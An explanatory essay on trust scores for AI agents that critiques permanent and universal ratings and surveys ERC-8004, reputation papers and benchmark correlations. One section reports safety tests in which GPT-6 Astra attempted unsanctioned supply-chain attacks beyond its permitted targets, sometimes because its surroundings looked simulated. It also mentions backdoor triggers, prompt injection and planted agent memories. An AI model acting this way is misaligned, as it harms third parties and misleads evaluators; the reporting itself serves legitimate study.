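# Permanent trust scores for AI agents: the case against them and the time-limited alternatives

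## What is a trust score for an AI agent, and why do people want one?

A trust score for an AI agent is a number or grade that summarizes the agent's past conduct or test results and is used to make decisions about it. People want such scores because agents buy and sell services from one another without a human introducing them. Suppose your agent is arranging a trip and has to pay a hotel in Osaka in yen. It cannot make the transfer itself, so it searches a directory and finds forty agents that offer to do it. Neither you nor your agent has dealt with any of them, and all forty describe themselves as fast and reliable. The one your agent chooses will receive your money and the hotel's bank details. A trust score for each, such as 0.93 for one and 0.41 for another, would make the choice much easier.

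An *AI agent* is an AI model together with the instructions, tools and memory that let it act for someone. Its *operator* is the person or organisation that runs it and can change those parts. Its *configuration* is the exact model, instructions, tools and memory in use at a given moment. If the operator swaps in a newer model, the configuration changes, but the agent probably keeps its *identifier*, the name, address or token by which others know it. An agent's *reputation* is what others can learn about its past conduct, which in practice they look up by identifier.

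*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines reputation as the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability, and trust as a private threshold that the party handing over a task sets for that task. A trust score falls between the two, because somebody else has turned the history into a number but you still have to decide how high it must be for your task. A score of 0.93 may be high enough for a taxi deposit and far too low for the down payment on a house. The agent's *authority* is what you then permit it to do, which is distinct from anyone's opinion of the agent.

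Critics of trust scores often confuse three properties. A score is *permanent* if it has no expiry date and old evidence in it never loses weight. It is *universal* if the same number is used for every task and every user. It is *static* if nobody updates it. The rating that the auction site eBay displayed for its sellers before 2003 was permanent and universal but not static. eBay counted the distinct users who had praised a seller, subtracted those who had complained, and showed the result on each auction page. The number changed whenever a new customer left a rating. But praise from years earlier counted as much as praise from the previous week, and eBay combined the ratings a person had earned as a buyer and as a seller. A one-off safety test, by contrast, is static but usually narrow in scope.

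A permanent archive of ratings is different from a permanent score. A system can store every rating forever and still use a score that fades with time, in which older ratings count for less.

### What reputation is for

A reputation helps people choose partners they know nothing else about. It also deters misconduct, because someone who cheats now will have fewer customers later. Most arguments for trust scores rely on both effects, but the evidence for the two differs in quality.

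The best-known test of how well reputation scores inform people is a field experiment. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, worked with an established dealer in vintage postcards, who was also a co-author. His eBay identity had a net feedback score above 2,000, with one negative rating. He created seven new seller identities with no feedback and put together 200 matched pairs of postcard lots. One lot from each pair, chosen at random, went on sale under the old name and the other under a new one. The two lots in each pair appeared two weeks apart, with the same starting price and the same information in a different layout, and the dealer gave every buyer the same service.

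Two pairs were dropped because of a pricing mistake, which left 198. The established identity sold 63% of its lots and the new ones 56%. Taking unsold lots into account, the researchers estimated that buyers would pay the established name 8.1% more, or about $1.23 on a lot at the median price of $14.99. (The working paper that Resnick and colleagues circulated in 2003 gave 7.6%, which some later writers repeat.) The estimate is imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from roughly a 1% discount to a 19% premium, and it passes the usual significance threshold only on a one-sided test. Past customers of the dealer also accounted for 24% of the bidding on lots under his old name and 11% under the new ones, so some or all of the premium may reflect buyers' own experience with the dealer rather than his public score.

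In a smaller follow-up, the researchers planted one or two complaints on some of the new identities and ran 35 more matched pairs. The complaints had no measurable effect on what buyers would pay. The sample was small, but the researchers guess that most buyers never clicked through to the comments and looked only at the net score, which hardly differed between the sellers. I find that plausible. Software can read comments much faster than a person can, but an agent instructed to "accept anyone above 0.9" will miss the complaints just as those buyers did.

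Whether a reputation deters cheating is harder to test. The dealer behaved well under every name, so his experiment could show what buyers pay for a reputation but not whether wanting to keep one makes sellers honest. Resnick and colleagues could not tell whether the premium outweighs what a seller might gain by cheating. In two laboratory games from 2003 that they review, players trusted strangers more when they could see how those strangers had behaved before, and the strangers proved more trustworthy. In one of the games, however, behaviour still fell short of what repeated dealings between the same partners produced.

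Deterrence carries over to AI agents only if someone cares about losing business. That is presumably the operator, who collects the fees and chooses the configuration. The evidence from postcard sales doesn't show whether a model itself behaves better at the prospect of a bad rating.

### The case for records that last and travel

Defenders of lasting reputation argue that without it, an agent with 3,000 clean transfers on one marketplace arrives at the next as an unknown. Customers there have to take the same risks again, and the agent has to accept worse terms until it has proved itself a second time. A record that follows the agent between marketplaces avoids both problems. It also pools evidence, so an agent with only five ratings on each of ten marketplaces can be judged on all fifty.

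An eBay seller with a bad record could register again at any time and start with a score of zero. Changing identities to escape a bad record is known as *whitewashing*. Resnick and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Friedman and Resnick, point out that buyers have to treat every newcomer with some suspicion because cheats can pass for newcomers. Honest newcomers would therefore also benefit if sellers couldn't shed a bad record.

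That second argument depends on the identifier more than on the record. A permanent record of every complaint against agent 4112 does little good if the agent's operator can register agent 4113 the next morning for a few cents. Lasting records prevent offenders from starting over only if a new identity is costly or the identifier can be traced to an operator who can be held accountable.

### What exists in 2026

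The most developed public system is ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) aims to let agents find and choose one another across organisations without prior trust. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* that the system launched on Ethereum's main network on 29 January 2026. By 13 May they counted more than 170,000 registered agents and over 150,000 feedback records on three blockchains, but most registrations did not lead to a working service, and coordinated accounts had left much of the feedback.

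The design has three registries, which are programs on the blockchain that anyone can consult.

The *Identity Registry* gives each agent a numbered, transferable token. The token points to a file, kept elsewhere, that describes the agent and lists the addresses where others can reach it. The owner can edit the file and sell the token.

The *Reputation Registry* collects feedback from an agent's clients. The agent's owner, and any address the owner has authorised to manage the agent, cannot rate it. The 2025 proposal also required the agent to authorise each client before that client could leave feedback. According to Xiong and colleagues, the ban on self-rating is the only remaining limit on who can leave feedback in the deployed version. A rating consists of a number, the position of its decimal point, and two free-form tags that name what the number measures. The contract stores these with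 a flag that marks revoked ratings. A longer file outside the blockchain can add the date, the task and proof that the client paid. Clients can revoke their feedback, but this only sets the flag, and the original rating stays readable. Anyone may attach a reply, for instance to show that the agent gave a refund.

The *Validation Registry* is for independent checks of an agent's work. A validator might run the job again with its own money at risk, supply a cryptographic proof that a computation was correct, or rely on tamper-resistant hardware that attests to the software inside it. This part of the design, which would test work directly, lags behind the part that gathers opinions. When Xiong and colleagues' data ended in May, the main networks they studied still had no Validation Registry. Base's *ERC-8004 Agent Registry*, the documentation for one of those networks, lists contracts only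 for identity and reputation, and 0G's *ERC-8004*, from another network, describes validation as optional and "still evolving".

ERC-8004 does not prescribe a single aggregate score, which the software vendor Ethernal describes as the standard's most consequential design choice. The examples that SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* copies from the specification show why combining ratings is a problem. One client rates quality and enters 87 out of 100, while another checks whether the agent's address responds and enters 1 for yes. The plain average is 44, which measures neither the agent's quality nor whether its address responds.

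The text that Ethereum publishes includes a function that returns an average, which can be filtered by reviewer and tag. It also includes a warning that results not filtered by reviewer are open to *Sybil attacks*, in which one party uses many identities to distort a rating system. This version of the function has no date filter, so a developer who uses its output directly in a marketplace has built something close to a permanent score, even though the standard does not require one. More careful aggregation is left to outside services, which can discount old ratings or ignore reviewers they do not know.

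*AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) proposes a format for trust scores within AGTP, a protocol for dealings between agents. The score runs from 0 to 1, and a recipient must not rely on it unless it includes the issuer's signature and the time it was computed. New agents should start in a neutral band of 0.40 to 0.60. Hood recommends that recipients accept a score up to 24 hours old for read-only queries, but no more than 30 seconds old for a payment.

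Each issuer decides how to calculate the score. Hood bases this on credit bureaus, which keep their formulas private and may disagree about the same person, and he invites the existing bureaus to become issuers. Issuers can break the score down into components such as verified origin and behavioural history. Identity has a separate grade, so an agent with a firmly verified identity can still score 0.30 for poor conduct.

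The 30-second limit applies to the age of the calculation, not the age of the evidence. An issuer could recompute a score every half minute from five years of ratings, all weighted equally. Hood even lists time in service, with a clean history, as a reason for a higher score. A fresh timestamp protects your Osaka payment against an outdated copy of the score, but it doesn't show that the conduct behind the score is recent.

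Neither document is an adopted standard. Ethereum's official page labels ERC-8004 a draft, though people already use its contracts. Hood's text is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that lapses after six months at most and should be cited only as work in progress. It expires on 30 December 2026, and Hood describes its list of components and method of computation as placeholders.

### Other grounds for trust

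Reputation is only one reason to rely on a stranger. Hu and Rong (2025) distinguish six in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, and the Osaka payment can illustrate them all. A *claim* is what the paying agent says about itself in its profile. A *brief* is a credential that someone vouches for, such as a signed statement that the operator holds a payments licence. *Proof* is cryptographic evidence of what the agent did, such as a signed receipt for the transfer. *Stake* is money that the agent or its operator deposits and loses if misconduct is shown. *Reputation* is feedback from earlier clients. *Constraint* is a limit on what the agent can do. For example, you might give it a single-use permission to send 40,000 yen to one account, which caps your loss however badly it behaves.

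ERC-8004 combines several of these. The registration file is a claim, client ratings supply reputation, and the validation registry is meant to add proof and stake.

According to Hu and Rong, reputation can cover qualities that nobody knows how to verify formally and can follow an agent's conduct over time, both of which the other mechanisms do badly. But it works only if clients report honestly, identities last long enough for history to matter, and agents value future business. Somebody also has to suffer the first bad transfer before a rating can warn the next client. And a good history does not protect an agent built on a language model from *prompt injection*, in which instructions hidden in text the agent reads, such as an invoice, hijack it.

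They conclude that reputation should be "a layered signal, never a single gate". They would use it to rank candidates and decide how often to check them, but would require proof and stake before actions that could do serious harm. They base this on the mechanisms' design and known attacks, and don't measure how much loss each mechanism prevents. Under this approach, the 0.93 score in the directory of forty agents could help an agent qualify for a higher spending limit on small, reversible payments, alongside a signed authorisation and a small deposit. For a large payment, the score could move the agent up the list, but the agent would still have to supply the proof.

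## Does an old record describe an agent whose parts have changed?

An old record may describe an agent that effectively no longer exists, because ratings stay with an identifier while the operator can replace everything behind it. Suppose the 0.93 agent in the Osaka directory earned its ratings on one model and now runs on another. If you paid for its services because of that score, you would be relying on the work of a model it no longer uses.

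In *Dissociative Identity*, Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) use this gap to argue against agent reputation in general. Hu and Rong had given reputation a supporting role a year earlier in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, but the new paper calls it "structurally inapplicable" to agents built on language models. Its title refers to dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has two or more distinct personality states with gaps in memory between them. Though their case doesn't depend on the analogy, they argue that a trust score for an agent is like a credit score for such a person, because the name stays the same while the one acting under it may change.

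### The argument step by step

Reputation is commonly used to inform clients and deter misconduct. These two uses form a loop in which clients judge each job, and their judgements determine whether the agent gets the next one and at what price.

Hu and colleagues then collect eight conditions from biology, game theory and economics that they consider necessary for the loop to work.

| Condition | What it requires | What breaks it in an agent, according to Hu and colleagues |
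|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | The party that earned the ratings is still the one acting | Interchangeable parts, easy copying |
| Costly identity | An offender can't cheaply start again under a new name | Interchangeable parts, easy copying |
| Behavioural continuity | Past conduct predicts later conduct | Interchangeable parts, changeable persona |
| Iteration | The same party returns for further dealings | Interchangeable parts, changeable persona |
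| Observability | Others see the conduct or receive reliable reports of it | Interchangeable parts, changeable persona |
| Memory | The rated party and the community both remember what happened | Detachable memory, easy copying |
| Sanction sensitivity | A bad rating hurts, and the rated party changes its ways | Detachable memory, easy copying |
| Social learning | Others see the penalty and learn from it | Detachable memory, easy copying |

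Nowak and Sigmund (2005) give a simple mathematical condition for how observable reputations must be. Suppose people help strangers because onlookers will reward them later. Cooperation can last only if *q* > *c*/*b*, where *q* is the probability of knowing a stranger's reputation, *c* is the cost of helping and *b* is the benefit to the person helped. If the cost is 2 and the benefit is 10, people must know the reputation of more than 20% of the strangers they meet. Replacing agents' parts would lower the effective value of *q*. If clients have records for 30% of agents but half of those records describe configurations that no longer run, clients know the reputations of only 15% of agents, which is too few for cooperation to last.

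The right-hand column of the table lists four features of language model agents. The first, *interchangeable parts*, covers the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the code that directs the agent's work, and the agent's memory, prompts, tool permissions and current task context. An operator can change each of these separately. Hu and colleagues, citing the 2025 AI Agent Index, report that most agents in it rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini, so many products share a model and differ only in the other parts.

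An agent has a *changeable persona* if the character it presents can shift with the text that shapes it. Deshpande and colleagues (2023), whom the paper cites, found that assigning a model a persona could increase the toxicity of its output up to sixfold. Lu and colleagues (2025) found that conversations resembling therapy or philosophy made models drift from their trained persona about seven times faster.

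*Detachable memory* matters mainly for punishment. A model's weights do not change while it is in use, so it learns nothing lasting from a bad rating. Hu and colleagues imagine telling an agent, in its context, that it has been punished. The agent may express regret convincingly, but the lesson disappears when the context resets. *Easy copying* lets an operator replace a punished agent with an identical one in seconds.

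The result is what the paper calls the gap between container and configuration. The container is the identifier to which clients attach ratings, and the configuration is what carries out the tasks. ERC-8004 records the container, so its ratings survive any change of model. A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, goes further and makes "opaque execution" a design principle. Clients see a profile that the agent's provider wrote but can't see what runs behind it.

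Hu and colleagues call the deliberate use of this gap *config-swap laundering*, but many replacements involve no fraud. A model provider may update the model behind a service without notice, so even the operator may not know that the agent has changed. Outsiders can also alter an agent. Dong and colleagues (2025) planted false memories in agents with a 98.2% success rate, using only ordinary queries. An operator who promised to report every change would therefore miss some.

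### One swap in numbers

If a payment agent's trust score is its share of successful transfers, an agent that has succeeded in 930 of 1,000 transfers has a score of 0.93. Its operator could then switch it to a cheaper model that succeeds only 70% of the time and keep the same identifier.

Just after the swap, the score is still 0.93. After 100 more transfers, of which 70 succeed, it is 1,000 out of 1,100, or about 0.91. A client who accepts any agent above 0.9 will keep using this one for about 150 transfers, of which about 45 will fail. A client with a threshold of 0.8 will keep using it for about 1,300 transfers, of which about 390 will fail. The delay increases with the length of the good record before the swap.

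A permanent score is even slower to reflect an improvement. Suppose another agent completed 410 of its first 1,000 transfers, and its operator then installs a model that succeeds 95% of the time. The agent would need about 9,800 more transfers to reach a score of 0.9, and few clients would trust it with the first hundred.

Each rating in this example was accurate when the client wrote it, so checks for fake reviews would find nothing wrong. The error comes from averaging the ratings of two configurations as if they were one.

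### Do versions behave differently enough to matter?

The more a swap changes an agent's configuration, the less useful its old record becomes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has compared several generations of OpenAI's models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes the institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra before its public release. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people's programs depend on.

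In the technical report *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave each model a difficult security exercise with a stated list of permitted targets. Internet access appeared to be on by accident, and most runs opened with a summary of earlier attempts that had all failed. Other language models simulated the network and the people on it. The institute had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters that OpenAI uses to block such activity. It ran each of 100 scenarios five times.

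The institute measured how often a model attempted, unasked, a complete attack on software outside the permitted targets. Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 never did, though it was tested on fewer scenarios. Some runs reached their limit before the model got that far, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

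Astra remarked more often than the older models that its surroundings looked simulated, and it sometimes gave this as a reason to go ahead. Souly and colleagues think this may explain part of the increase, but they can't tell how much. The difference between versions is large in the test, but how much of it would appear on a real network is uncertain.

A smaller experiment in the same report changed the user's message but not the model. In ten scenarios where Astra had most often gone out of bounds, the researchers added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. If one sentence can make that much difference, a record that lists only an agent's model leaves out something important. The researchers don't say whether the sentence would work as well in an operator's standing instructions.

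OpenAI's own tests of the same two models point in the opposite direction. In its safety overview, OpenAI says that Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take harmful or unauthorised actions in realistic browsing and office environments, and that it resisted prompt injection better. In the system card, the safety document that accompanies the model, OpenAI reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. The security vendor Socket's post *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes another OpenAI result, in which Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%.

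OpenAI has an interest in good news about its new model, but the results can all be true. An agent may become more careful in ordinary office work and less careful after repeated failure in a hard security exercise. If so, a client can't reliably carry an old rating across a model change with a fixed correction, because raising or lowering every Sol-era score would make the scores wrong for some tasks.

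Ability changes between versions as well. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a later test in which AISI asked models to take control of part of a simulated company network with strong defences. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and Sol failed every time. AISI had requested the break-in and disabled the models' safeguards, so the test did not measure obedience. But an agent that never broke into anything in 3,000 jobs may have respected the limits, or it may have lacked the skill to get past them. A new model can give the agent that skill without changing its record. The change can be large even when the version number barely moves. The median time for the task fell from 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra.

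These tests compared models under unusual pressure, and none followed a rated agent through a swap on a working marketplace. They show that a swap can change conduct a great deal, but not how often it does. For routine payments, two versions may perform so similarly that clients never notice.

### When the identifier is sold

An operator can also sell an agent's identity without changing its parts. ERC-8004 makes this easy because each identity is a transferable token and the ratings are attached to the token's number. If a score of 0.93 lets its holder charge a dollar more per transfer on 2,000 transfers a month, it brings in an extra $2,000 a month. An operator who plans to close the business would make more money by selling the token than by abandoning it.

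Selling an agent's token transfers its rating, but not necessarily its software. In the public discussion of the standard by De Rossi and colleagues, one developer imagines buying the token of a trading agent with a score of 100 and a past profit of 200%. The buyer must "somehow get the same agentic framework" running on another machine, and might then earn only 20%, or lose 20% because the market has fallen. The developer concludes that such ratings are of little use because an agent never does the same job twice in the same way.

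That conclusion goes too far. A surgeon's record helps predict how often operations will go well, even though no two are alike. The falling market is a separate problem because it changes the conditions of the job, not the agent. The software is the serious worry, because if the buyer runs a different configuration, the old ratings no longer describe either the system that acts or the person responsible for it.

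An agent's record is still informative after a sale if the buyer takes over the whole business and leaves the configuration alone, much as a restaurant's reviews are if the new owner keeps the cooks. Clients mainly need to know that a sale took place. The blockchain shows when a token moves from one owner's address to another, so a marketplace could flag ratings from before that date. It would miss a sale in which the seller hands over the private key to the owner's address, or sells the company that holds it, because the token never moves.

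Another participant in the discussion would instead make reputation tradeable. Agents would convert a good record into tokens that they could sell or lend to newcomers, so that trust becomes "accumulable, inheritable capital". An agent could then hold a good record it had not earned. Agents would also have to put up a stake, part of which would be burned if independent judges confirmed misconduct. The stake protects clients better than the inherited record does, because the agent's current operator stands to lose the money.

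### Can the operator bear the reputation?

*Dissociative Identity* bases much of its case on what an agent cannot do, such as remember a punishment or suffer from it. The operator can do both, so a client may reasonably ask why the agent's limits matter.

If the score belongs to a payment company instead of its agent, and the company has to register under its legal name, only one of the eight conditions remains in doubt. The company persists from year to year, remembers its complaints, loses income when its ratings fall, watches what happens to competitors and can't easily start over. The doubtful condition is behavioural continuity, because a careful company may still install a model that handles yen badly. But a company that could lose a score of 0.93 has a reason to test the new model before it switches. Clients can then use its reputation to judge how well it chooses and checks configurations,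 a habit that may outlast any one configuration.

Hu and colleagues accept this for what they call Level 1, today's services with an identifiable operator. At Level 2, tasks pass through so many agents that the person who takes the blame had little understanding of, or control over, what happened. At Level 3 there is nobody to blame, for instance because another agent created the agent or its owner abandoned it while it was still running. Hu and colleagues expect the market to move towards Levels 2 and 3, and point to agents that already control their own wallets. These examples show that Level 3 is possible, but not that it will be common, and a marketplace could refuse to list an agent without a responsible operator. ERC-8004 imposes no such rule, since an owner's address need not lead to a named person or company.

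A related proposal, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan and others, 2024), would give AI systems persistent identifiers, like the tail numbers of aircraft. Hu and colleagues describe it as linking each identifier to safety certificates, the deployer's identity and a history of incidents. They object that an airframe is physically stable and that modifying one leaves traces and requires new certification, while an agent's configuration can change silently. They are right about the difference, but tail numbers are informative partly because aviation rules require new certification after a modification, and a similar rule could apply to agents. An incident history is also useful for more than prediction. Even if the faulty configuration is gone, investigators can use the identifier to find the deployer and ask what else it runs. Hu and colleagues call such identifiers necessary, though insufficient for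 reputation.

People also change, and we still rely on their reputations. Hu and colleagues answer that humans differ in kind from agents, because nobody can copy a human being, reset one to an earlier state or secretly substitute someone else under the same name. This seems right for punishment, but prediction depends more on how fast a party changes and whether others can see it. A company may replace its entire staff over twenty years, which gives its customers time to notice, while an agent's operator can make an equivalent change overnight.

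### Inapplicable, or in need of a reset?

If an agent's parts have not changed, the paper's own account of memory counts in favour of reputation. The fixed weights that prevent an agent from learning from punishment also prevent it from gradually putting in less effort or starting to steal after 1,000 honest jobs. As long as the model, instructions, tools and memory stay the same, last month's results may predict next month's better than they would for a person.

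Predictions from a record are still imperfect. An agent's conduct can drift over a long conversation, and Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to behave well under evaluation and switch behaviour when a trigger appeared. A record also covers only the kinds of situation that clients have observed. These limits call for caution about what a record covers, but it still has some value.

The paper nearly concedes this. It attributes the success of RepuNet, a reputation system for simulated groups of agents, to persistent identities, stable configurations and the absence of attackers. It also says that reputation cannot support expectations about an agent's inner commitments, but says only that changes to the agent "degrade" predictions based on statistical regularities.

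Hu and colleagues propose to link an agent's identity cryptographically to its configuration, so that any change to the model, prompt, tools or memory triggers a new evaluation and a "reputation reset". A reset only makes sense if the reputation is useful between resets. Their argument therefore supports a narrower claim than "structurally inapplicable", namely that a record should not pass unmarked from one configuration to another. They do not measure how well ratings predict conduct before or after a configuration change, and the broader claim would need that evidence.

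One difficulty with resetting an agent's record when the agent changes is deciding what counts as a change. An agent that remembers its customers has a slightly different memory after every job, and if each addition wiped the record, the agent would never build one up. Hu and colleagues list this granularity problem as unsolved and say that an identity cannot realistically reflect every change in real time.

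A full reset also discards evidence that may still be relevant. If the agent with 930 successes in 1,000 transfers switches to a new model that completes 35 of its first 50, its permanent score only falls from 0.93 to 0.92. A score that starts from nothing is 0.70, which happens to be correct here, but such scores are unreliable at first. After only ten jobs, seven successes would have been compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. A compromise is to keep the old average but weight it as if it came from only 20 jobs, which gives a score of 0.77 after the 50 new transfers. How much weight the old record deserves depends on how similarly the two configurations perform the task in question. The contradictory results for Astra and Sol suggest that nobody should assume much similarity without a test.

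If editing one line of a prompt erased all complaints against an agent, operators would make trivial edits to whitewash bad records. After a change, the agent should therefore lose the authority its old successes earned until the new configuration shows that it deserves it, but the complaints should stay on the operator's record.

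## Can one number serve every task and every user?

A single trust score can't serve every task, because an agent's good work on one kind of task can hide its bad work on another, even if nobody has altered the agent. Suppose two agents in the Osaka directory both do translations and payments, and each has finished 1,000 jobs.

| | Translations | Payments | All jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 891 of 900 succeeded (99%) | 59 of 100 succeeded (59%) | 950 of 1,000 (95%) |
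| Agent B | 855 of 900 succeeded (95%) | 95 of 100 succeeded (95%) | 950 of 1,000 (95%) |

Two agents, A and B, can both have a trust score of 0.95 but suit different tasks. If A fails 41% of its payments and B fails only 5%, B is the better choice for paying a hotel bill. A client who needs a contract translated should still choose A if it fails 1% of translation jobs and B fails 5%.

The average also depends on which jobs clients brought. With 500 translations and 500 payments at the same success rates, A would have a score of 0.79. With 1,000 translations and no payments, it would have a score of 0.97, although its ability to make a payment would be the same.

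Real agents specialise. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) compared 14 agents on AppWorld, a public benchmark of tasks in everyday apps. A different agent came first in each of three categories: phone tasks, Venmo payments and Spotify tasks. The Venmo and Spotify winners both ran on GPT-4o, so the difference between them came from the software around the model. However, the models are now old, and choosing the best agent for each skill was only slightly better than always using the best agent overall.

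### How reliable is reliable enough?

Clients also differ in how much reliability they need. Let *G* be what you gain if a job succeeds, *L* what you lose if it fails, and *p* the chance of success. On average, delegating the job brings you *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which is positive only if

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

If a successful payment saves you $10 worth of trouble and a failed one costs you $90, *L* is 9 times *G* and delegating is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 0.9. If a failure would cost you $9,990 instead, *L* is 999 times *G* and the threshold is 0.999. Agent B succeeds in 95% of payments, so it is good enough for the first job but much too risky for the second.

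The formula assumes that you care only about the average result and that your alternative is to do nothing. If you could make the payment yourself for a net gain of *V*, the threshold becomes (*L* + *V*) / (*G* + *L*). If *V* is $5, the threshold in the first case rises from 0.9 to 0.95, and B is no longer clearly worth using. Someone whom a single failure would ruin should set an even higher threshold.

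Two clients can apply their own thresholds to the same success rate for payments, as in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. A badge that reads "trusted" doesn't allow this, because its issuer has already chosen the threshold.

To be 95% confident that an agent's true success rate is above 0.9, you need to see about 29 successes in a row, and for 0.999 you need about 3,000. A busy translation agent will reach 3,000 jobs quickly, but those jobs are little evidence of how reliably it handles payments.

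### Separate records for separate work

One solution is to keep a separate record for each kind of work. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes this for marketplaces where agents debug, repair and audit software. Each finished job produces an entry that lists the agent, task, outcome and time, how the work was checked, and how strong that check was. The entry also records any later disputes, reversals and penalties.

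Checks are ranked by strength. Static analysis, in which a tool examines code without running it, ranks below automated tests, which rank below a review by an expert who tries to break the work. The system sorts the entries into *reputation cards*, one for each kind of work, and gives more weight to recent jobs and strong checks. A policy engine then uses the relevant card to determine which agent gets a job, what data and tools that agent may use, how closely to check the result and how large a stake to require.

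Chishti and colleagues give the example of a security audit of a program that handles $10 million. Agent α has done 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, checked by automated tests, and ten security tasks checked only by automated scanners. Agent β has done 50 debugging tasks at 88% and 30 security audits at 85%, and experts reviewed the audits by hand. A single score would probably favour α. AgentReputation compares only the security records, where β has more evidence and stronger checks. Its policy engine could reject α or require a larger stake from it.

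Chishti and colleagues propose AgentReputation but report no test of it. The example also shows that a separate record can hold too few results for a precise estimate. About 26 successes in 30 audits are compatible with a true success rate from 69% to 96%, a wide range when $10 million is at risk.

A weighted score requires someone to decide how many passed scans are worth one expert review, and ranking the checks doesn't supply that number. Chishti and colleagues list how to measure strength as an open question, along with how finely to divide the kinds of work.

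Their complete separation of debugging from security also seems too strict. They are right that skill at one doesn't guarantee skill at the other, but an agent that finds ordinary bugs well may be better than average at finding security holes, so separating the two completely may discard useful evidence. The case for strict separation is stronger when the score is for a person, and the EU's AI Act restricts some scores that penalise people in unrelated contexts.

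### Reputation that passes on by topic

*TrustFlow* (Seliuchenko, 2026) avoids fixed categories by representing an agent's reputation as a vector, a list of numbers that you can picture as an arrow. The arrow's direction represents the agent's field of expertise, and its length represents how much reputation the agent has. The method adapts PageRank, Google's early algorithm for ranking web pages, which treats a page as important if important pages link to it. In TrustFlow, an agent gains reputation when reputable agents hire it, and the topic of the job controls how much reputation passes to it.

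The system updates the reputation *R* of every agent *j* in repeated rounds:

*R*new[*j*] = *d* × Σ *w*(*i*→*j*) *f*(*R*[*i*], *e*) + (1 − *d*) × *T*[*j*] + *C*[*j*]

The sum runs over every agent *i* that has dealt with *j*. The weight *w* is the share of *i*'s dealings that were with *j*, with paid work counted more heavily, and *e* is a vector for the topic of those dealings. *T* is a starting reputation based on the agent's public content, and *C* adds evidence from outside the marketplace. The damping factor *d*, set at 0.85, limits how much reputation passes between agents.

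The function *f* filters reputation by topic. Seliuchenko tries five versions. One, called projection, multiplies the topic vector by the part of the sender's reputation that points in the same direction. With only two topics, translation and payments, a translator might have a reputation of (0.9, 0.1). If it hires an agent for a payment task, which has the topic vector (0, 1), it passes on only (0, 0.1) before weighting. A payment specialist with a reputation of (0.1, 0.9) would pass on (0, 0.9). The translator therefore adds little to the payment agent's reputation, despite its own high score in translation.

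Each round shrinks the difference between any two sets of starting values because the damping factor is below 1, and Seliuchenko proves that the values converge to a single result. Clients can then search in ordinary language. The system turns each query into the same kind of 384-number vector and ranks agents by how far their reputation vectors extend in the query's direction.

Seliuchenko tested TrustFlow on a constructed marketplace of 50 agents in eight fields, including medicine, law and finance. The marketplace had 70 interactions with a known topic and 612 blind ones, for which the system had to guess the topic from the two agents' profiles. For each of ten queries, Seliuchenko counted how many of the top five agents worked in the right field. With the best version of *f*, 78% of them did. With 156 interactions of known topic and no blind ones, the best version reached 88%, or 98%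 if an agent's second field also counted. Four simulated attacks lowered the 78% by at most 4 points.

The test had ten queries with five places each, so 4 points is only two agents out of 50. A bigger problem is that the test counted any agent in the right field as correct. Agents A and B both offer payments, so either would have counted, even though A fails 41% of the time. The basic formula doesn't separate them by their results either, because a failed job passes on as much reputation as a successful one unless somebody flags it. Seliuchenko also doesn't report how a single-score ranking would have done on the same queries.

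TrustFlow's reputations are not universal, but they are permanent, which Seliuchenko names as a limitation.

### The case for a general score

Defenders of general scores can reply that a model good at one task tends to be good at others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Benchmarks from different categories, such as maths and coding, correlated nearly as strongly (0.68) as benchmarks from the same category (0.79).

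This agreement lets Epoch AI combine 41 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI estimates how hard each benchmark is by using the results of models that took several of them, and a model scores higher for doing better on the harder ones. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also supports a general factor. In its analysis of 156 models on ten benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation.

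Benchmark scores also show signs of specialisation. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one main component that accounts for about half the variation in scores, and a second, much weaker one. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on the second, which reflects strength at agentic tasks and weakness at vision and advanced maths. The post leaves open whether the main component reflects a single ability or developers working on every skill at once. If it is the latter, a client could infer little from a high general score about a skill that no developer had worked on. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that the main component's share of the variation on four benchmarks fell from 92% to 64% after models specialised in reasoning appeared, but the later figure is based on only four models.

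Scores on different benchmarks are correlated, so a general score is a reasonable first guess about an agent with no record in the job at hand. It helps less in choosing among agents on sale today. Epoch warns that including models released years apart raises the correlations, because such models rank similarly on almost any benchmark, and few clients are choosing between models that far apart in age. Many agents also run on the same model, so a score for the model can't distinguish them. Finally, the correlations reflect how agents rank, not how often they succeed, so an agent could rank first at both translation and payments and still fail 41% of its payments.

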